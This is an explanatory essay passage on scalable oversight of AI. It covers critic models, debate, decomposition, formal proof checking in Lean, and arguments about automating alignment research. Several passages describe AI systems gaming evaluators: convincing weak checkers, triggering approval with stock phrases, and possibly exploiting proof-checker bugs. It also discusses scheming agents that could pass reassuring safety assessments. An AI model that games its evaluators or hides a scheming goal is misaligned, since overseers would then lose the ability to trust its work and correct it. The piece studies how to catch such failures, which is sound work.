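A model critic reads an output and points out possible problems, so the reviewer can confirm a specific objection instead of searching the whole output. To train a critic called CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had the contractors who inserted bugs into programs rank several criticisms of each altered program. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train the critic. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a criticism had found it. On programs without an inserted bug,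 they agreed with one another less often and might have struggled to judge obscure objections.

Contractors preferred the critic's comments to human reviewers' comments in 63% of cases on bugs ChatGPT had produced itself, and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the critic's training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to find as many inserted bugs.

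The critic also invented problems. Longer criticisms found more real bugs but contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate criticisms and selecting one based on its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. When contractors started from the critic's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer problems. The work is from 2024 and used a GPT-4 family model, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current models.

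A critic that invents problems can still save reviewers time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the critic finds the flaw in 40 of them but invents a problem in 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 17% of its objections are real, but checking all 230 at three minutes each takes 11.5 hours, while reading all 1,000 outputs at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours. The larger risk is that reviewers believe the invented problems. If they accepted half of them, they would wrongly reject 10% of the sound outputs, and the earlier calculation shows how much extra auditing wrong rejections can require.

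A critic may also overlook a flaw for the same reason as the model that made it, since the two may share training data or even weights. If the critic raises no objections, the reviewer may check less carefully than she would have without it.

### Debate, decomposition and readable solutions

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person or a weaker model judges. This can save the judge time if the opponent points to the step where an argument goes wrong. Checking an argument of 64 steps at ten minutes each takes more than ten hours, but ruling on one disputed step takes ten minutes. Even if the opponent could only tell which half of the remaining argument contained the error, six rounds would narrow it down to a single step.

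Debate works only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge can understand the disputed step. McAleese and colleagues note that the experiments in which debate helped people mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. These early tests were easy because a debater could quote the text that contained the answer. But an argument about whether an experiment supports a theory may depend on a step that even experts dispute.

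Decomposition splits a task into parts that are meant to be easier to check. A reviewer who can't assess a 60-page report may be able to check one calculation in it, and 50 reviewers can each check one. But the report can still be wrong even if every part is right, for example because it leaves out the most important evidence. Bowkis and colleagues add that some parts will still need difficult judgments, whereas existing methods assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this holds for alignment research.

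A developer can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check, for example by rewarding a solution only when it is correct and a much weaker checker accepts it. A model rewarded only for correctness may write correct work that people can't confirm, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers to questions. Rewarding the checker's acceptance alone teaches the model to convince a weak checker, which is the same pressure that led the students to approve broken programs.

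Because the first condition needs known answers, this training only works directly on tasks that someone can already check. The developer has to hope that the model keeps its readable style on other tasks. If it does, the benefit could be large, because a reviewer who stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile misses half as many flaws of a given kind if those flaws take half as long to find. But reviewers can also trust readable work more than they should, as participants did with longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. A fair test would be to plant flaws in both ordinary and readable solutions and compare how many flaws reviewers miss in each, rather than ask reviewers how clear the solutions seem.

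### Seventeen million lines

Formal proof takes this idea furthest. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

Machine checking can allow even a very long output to be verified quickly, as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would take almost 200 days, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, in a proof that relies on set theory, to be unable to accept a false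 proof. All the checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not affect the result.

People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. An expert would easily notice this mistake, and in this case it would also come to light because nobody could prove the false statement.

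For the Riemann hypothesis, this part took little extra work because the vetted statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The community copied it into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Other statements take much more work to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false and therefore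 impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem weaker, since a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

The theorem stated in the code may also differ from the one a reader expects. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A developer who rewarded a system for every proof that passed the checker would have to prevent it from proving something easier instead. This takes human judgment, though usually much less than reading the proof would.

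### Optimizing less where nobody can check

If no available check can detect the flaws, a developer can reduce optimization pressure by training for fewer steps, choosing among fewer candidates, or penalizing outputs that differ greatly from those of the original model. This might have helped in the experiments by Reddy M and Karmakar and by Mahmoud and colleagues, where quality sometimes rose and then fell as optimization continued.

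In both cases the researchers found the peak with a better measure that was not used in the selection or training. A developer without such a measure can't tell whether training has gone too far or should continue. Stopping early limits the damage from an unreliable reward, but it gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought.

The alternative is to train on tasks that people can check and rely on *generalization*, meaning that what the model learns there carries over to other tasks. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest, but has no good way to grade the designs. The developer instead trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This might teach it a lot about what drives models' behavior. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the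 model may learn only to predict their results.

The same difficulty arises in measuring how well any skill carries over to a harder task, because there must be a way to grade that task. Success on other tasks without clear criteria is weak evidence that skills carry over. Models write well, for instance, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train for it directly.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test that partly avoid this problem. One uses tasks that only experts can check. Developers could train a model with only non-expert supervision, then have experts measure how well it does. The other uses research finished after the model's training data was collected, so the researchers have answers that the model couldn't have learned from that data. Good results would support relying on generalization, though perhaps not for work that even experts can't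 check.

### The argument about automated alignment research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* applies these concerns to a leading proposal for making very capable AI systems safe, which is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research. In the version Bowkis and colleagues discuss, each generation of agents works with people to study the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

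According to this argument, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, the assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong, because it depends on two kinds of judgment that people make unreliably. The first is deciding how much indirect evidence reveals. Researchers have to rely on such evidence because they can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. The second is combining many such findings.

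Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find. Training agents for human approval would leave in place the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make errors that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. They can produce more research than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for anyone to follow. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes.

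The last point matters most when researchers combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an agent isn't scheming but all rest on the same assumption about how agents work. Suppose we start by considering scheming and not scheming equally likely. If the assumption holds, a study always gives a reassuring result for a harmless agent and does so half the time for a scheming one. Ten independent reassuring results would then lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case every study gives a reassuring result whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and even a hundred more such papers would barely reduce it. Each paper could be sound if the assumption holds, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

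Other sciences often recover from shared mistakes because later experiments expose them. In oversight, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The evidence for the part of the argument about optimization pressure is mixed. Training did make broken programs harder for the students to reject, but the rubric judges' mix of mistakes hardly changed. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, though they expect this to change as agents take on harder work. The problem of combining evidence is the stronger part of the argument because it doesn't depend on optimization pressure.

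Critics could, for example, accept the argument for some parts of alignment research and automate the rest. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts seem easier to evaluate than others. Bowkis and colleagues anticipate something like this reply, arguing that even apparently clear-cut work, such as automated tests for bad behavior, involves many small judgments about which behaviors to look for and how to present the results. These small judgments affect the large ones, but people could measure how much by independently repeating a sample of the work.

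A critic can also point out that developers can test AI research agents in ways they can't test human researchers. They can give an agent thousands of problems with known answers, or run it repeatedly on the same evidence with one assumption changed. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would measure how often the second team misses each kind of error. But the hidden errors might differ from those that agents make unintentionally, and the exercise can't include a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

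A third reply is that early mistakes need not be catastrophic. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, and developers limit what it can do, people may discover a wrong assessment while the damage is still small. This seems reasonable for systems whose misbehavior people can recognise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it will work for systems more capable than people, because current models often reveal their misbehavior by stating their intentions or doing something obviously deceptive.

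### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about automated research rests on the more general idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that this is true in many domains, including alignment research. He repeats the claim for academic research in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, but acknowledges exceptions, such as encrypting a message, which is much easier than breaking the encryption.

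In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes the intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He traces it to the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. But NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions, so this belief doesn't tell us how common such problems are. Outside NP, producing a solution can be easier than checking it. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

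A customer can avoid having to judge every possible program by asking for one that obviously stops, or one that comes with a proof, and sending back anything she can't follow. A proof checker works this way, but for much sound and useful work, such as a business plan, nobody can write a proof.

A flaw can also be anywhere in a large piece of work, so the reviewer has to check all of it. Leike's side has a good reply for flaws already found, because a programmer can usually confirm a reported security hole quickly even if finding it took weeks. This is why critics and debate might help. But a developer who repairs every reported hole still can't be sure that there are no others.

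A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that training for a reviewer's approval also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer, and that checking is no longer the easier task when this is the main problem. According to a reply, it is very unclear how serious the problem is for alignment research. Persuasive bad proposals may far outnumber good ones, but the seriousness of the problem probably depends on how often a system actually produces each kind.

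Whether checking work is generally easier than producing it matters less for the design of oversight than both sides suggest. Suppose a study takes 1,000 hours to do and a flaw in it takes 50 hours to find on average. Checking is then 20 times easier than producing, but a reviewer with one hour will miss the flaw 98% of the time. If an AI system can do the study in an afternoon, finding the flaw takes longer than doing the work. A developer needs to know how many flaws a reviewer finds in the time available, and whether the reviewer approves sound work more often than flawed work.

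### What changes if reachability matters more

All this advice assumes that hard-to-check errors are the ones to worry about. If reachability predicts exploits better than difficulty of checking does, developers should instead start by probing their evaluators, before training, for errors that are easy to trigger.

Developers could collect several thousand outputs from the untrained system, run the evaluator on them, and use deep audits to find wrong approvals. Then they would look for features that the wrongly approved outputs share, such as a stock phrase or a particular format. For each feature, they would measure how common it is and whether outputs with it tend to be better or worse than other attempts, as Egashira and colleagues did. They should also try nearly empty outputs, deliberately padded ones, and answers that are off by one, since some evaluators approve these too.

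Developers would repair evaluator errors in a different order if they ranked them by how often they come up in training instead of by how hard they are to check. Suppose an evaluator misses a flaw that takes an hour to find and occurs in 0.01% of outputs. It also approves any answer that opens with a certain phrase, which occurs in 10% of outputs and usually comes with worse work. In the first 10,000 attempts, the subtle flaw would appear about once and the phrase about 1,000 times. A developer who started with the errors that are hardest to check might work for weeks on the subtle flaw, while ranking by frequency would put the phrase first, and that repair would take an afternoon. Tasks that are easy to check would also need more attention, because a badly written rounding rule can do as much damage as a tired reviewer.

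Probing can miss rare behaviors. A behavior that never appears in 3,000 sampled outputs could still plausibly occur once in every 1,000 outputs, which is often enough to appear many times in a long training run. Developers would also have to repeat the probing as the system changes, to catch exploits that develop gradually, like the strange strings in the *Gaia2* messages. The proxy audit by Arunkumar and colleagues is another reason for caution, because it predicted the type of failure but not the amount of damage.

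Lean's developers recently dealt with a similar problem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's proof checkers within a short time. Some worried that an AI agent asked for a proof would exploit such a bug instead. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being explicitly asked to. This fits the reachability view, because a bug that lets a false proof through may be both very hard to notice and almost impossible to trigger by accident.

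The developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, so that a bug in one would probably not be in the others. There are now 36. Breitner also built con-leche, one of the two checkers with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. If the formal proof and its assumptions hold, an agent can't find a false proof that con-leche accepts, however long it searches.
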